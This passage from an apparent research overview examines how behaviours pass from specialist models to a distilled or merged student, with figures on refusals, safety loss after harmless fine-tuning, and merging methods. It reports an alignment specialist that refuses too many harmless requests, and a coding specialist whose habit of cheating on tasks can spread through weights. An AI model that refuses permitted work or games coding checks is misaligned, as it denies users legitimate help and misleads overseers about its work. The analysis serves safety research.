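On these figures, the student kept about 43% of the specialist's gain in refusing harmful requests and only 16% of its new tendency to refuse harmless ones. The safety tasks included five harmful requests for every harmless one, which may be why the specialist became too cautious. The student's more permissive behaviour could come from the agentic specialist, its own fine-tuning or incomplete learning. Testing the agentic specialist on the same requests would help separate these explanations.

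In early versions, increasing the alignment specialist from 100 to 501 billion parameters with the same data and training nearly halved unnecessary refusals but lowered its pass rate on harmful requests by 3.1%.

Beam's developers also tested directly for context-dependent behaviour, which they call "split-braining". They placed hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant loss in reasoning. But the models sometimes failed to respond to small changes in a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger conversational cues before they showed the behaviour learned from the alignment specialist. Habits learned from the agentic specialist's kind of prompt were evidently hard to override. The test mainly covered reasoning and format. A similar test could place a chance to cheat, or a harmful request, inside a coding task.

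### Safety that survives later training

A developer can also use distillation to pass on safety alone. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher, SafeLM, that was trained throughout pretraining on web text rewritten to be safer. Models trained this way tend to stay safe after further fine-tuning, but SafeLM is weak in general ability, so the team wanted to transfer this lasting safety to a more capable student.

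The student wrote continuations of SafeLM's training texts, which included refusal dialogues and rewritten web pages, and SafeLM scored the continuations by reverse KL. The student also trained on ordinary instruction data, including examples of safe answers, to preserve its other abilities. The team measured how many harmful requests each model answered, then fine-tuned the model on harmless school mathematics and measured again. The table gives averages for 1.7-billion-parameter models over four safety tests and four general ability tests.

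| Model | Harmful requests answered, before | After mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, after ordinary safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Standard model with ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| On-policy student of a teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| Off-policy student of SafeLM | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| On-policy student of SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

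All of these models looked safe before the mathematics training, and the on-policy student of SafeLM stood out only afterwards. The off-policy student had the same teacher but used forward KL, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on the student's own rollouts. Because a good safety score can disappear after a little harmless training, developers who plan to train a combined model further, or to release its weights for others to train, should repeat the safety tests after a short run of such training.

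SafeLM also improved larger students from the Llama family, which use a different tokenizer. After the mathematics training, an 8-billion-parameter student answered 11.9% of harmful requests, compared with 16.7% for the same model with ordinary safety training. For a 3-billion-parameter student, the rates were 11.6% and 18.7%. The training method matches tokens with identical spelling and compares the rest by rank. Comparing all tokens by rank alone raised the smaller student's rate to 23.6%, which was worse than training without SafeLM.

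The protection has limits. When harmful examples made up 10% of the later training data, the 1.7-billion-parameter student answered 51.0% of harmful requests, compared with 57.4% for the model with ordinary safety training. At 20%, the two performed about the same, although SafeLM itself stayed much safer. Shang and colleagues had only one safety-pretrained teacher, so a different teacher might pass on more or less protection.

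### How far a safety teacher's influence reaches

A safety teacher can affect a student's behavior beyond the prompts it scores. SafeLM processes only text, but it also made a model that accepts images more resistant to harmful requests. After fine-tuning on science questions, that model answered 8.8% of harmful requests, compared with 33.3% for a version with ordinary safety training. Askin and colleagues almost completely restored alignment in misaligned students by having an aligned teacher supervise them on general prompts.

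In these experiments, however, no other teacher was training the student toward different behavior. A safety specialist that never scores coding prompts can influence coding only indirectly, and the template results from Guo and colleagues suggest that such influence can be weak even when the requests are the same and only the format differs. A safety specialist is therefore likely to help most in domains that no specialist covers. If the coding specialist directly teaches the student to cheat, the developer would do better to fix that specialist or have the safety specialist score some coding prompts too.

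### Whether merging carries bad behaviour

Merging weights involves no routing, so the combined model uses the same weights for every prompt. Adding a specialist's task vector brings in the cheating along with the coding skill, because the vector contains every change from the specialist's training.

The merging method affects how much of a specialist's bad habit survives. Suppose one of four specialists increased a parameter behind the habit by 0.4, and the other three left it unchanged. Averaging raises that parameter by 0.1 in the merged model. TIES with a coefficient of 1 raises it by the full 0.4, because it averages only over the specialists that changed the parameter. This protects rare skills from dilution, but it would also protect a rare bad habit. Behaviour doesn't change in proportion to a parameter, so we can't use these numbers to predict how often the merged model would misbehave.

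Some evidence suggests that adding weights can change how safe a model is. RESTA, one of the methods Guo and colleagues used for comparison, adds a "safety vector" to a compromised model by task arithmetic. When the attack and the repair both used Llama's own template, RESTA reduced harmful answers from 62.1% to 6.3%, and the model kept almost all of its skill at database queries. With a minimal template for the repair and the test, the model still answered 53.1% of harmful requests, and its accuracy on database queries fell to 3.6%. Another method, which restores some weights to their original values, left harmful answers at 30.9% with matching templates.

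This evidence is indirect because the team was repairing a single model, not merging several specialists. Still, it shows that weight arithmetic can change safety behaviour substantially and that the result can depend on the template. A merged model therefore needs the same tests as a distilled one. Testing also matters when a recipe merges first and distils afterwards, because the student may start distillation with a specialist's bad behaviour.

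### What model reports disclose

The Beam report discloses a fair amount about how behavior passed from teacher to student, including the routing probabilities, the changes in refusals at each stage and the result of the split-braining test. It also covers outside evaluations of reward hacking and of prompt injection, which is an attempt to take control of a model through hidden instructions.

The report's table comparing the student with its teachers is less helpful for tracing a habit. It covers skills and abstention, and omits each specialist's scores on the kinds of task that specialist did not supervise. The alignment specialist, for example, has no coding scores. This is reasonable for comparing skills, but a developer checking whether a behaviour has spread needs those missing scores. The report describes the split-braining test but gives no scores for it.

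The Solar Open 2 report names its safety and abstention specialists and explains how the student learns from them. Its main comparison with other models has three groups (knowledge and reasoning, agent tasks, and Korean), none of them for safety or abstention.

To work out how much of a habit the student picked up from the specialists, an outside reader would need to know how often the starting checkpoint, each specialist and the student show it on the same tests. Developers rarely release their specialists, so outsiders usually can't measure these rates.
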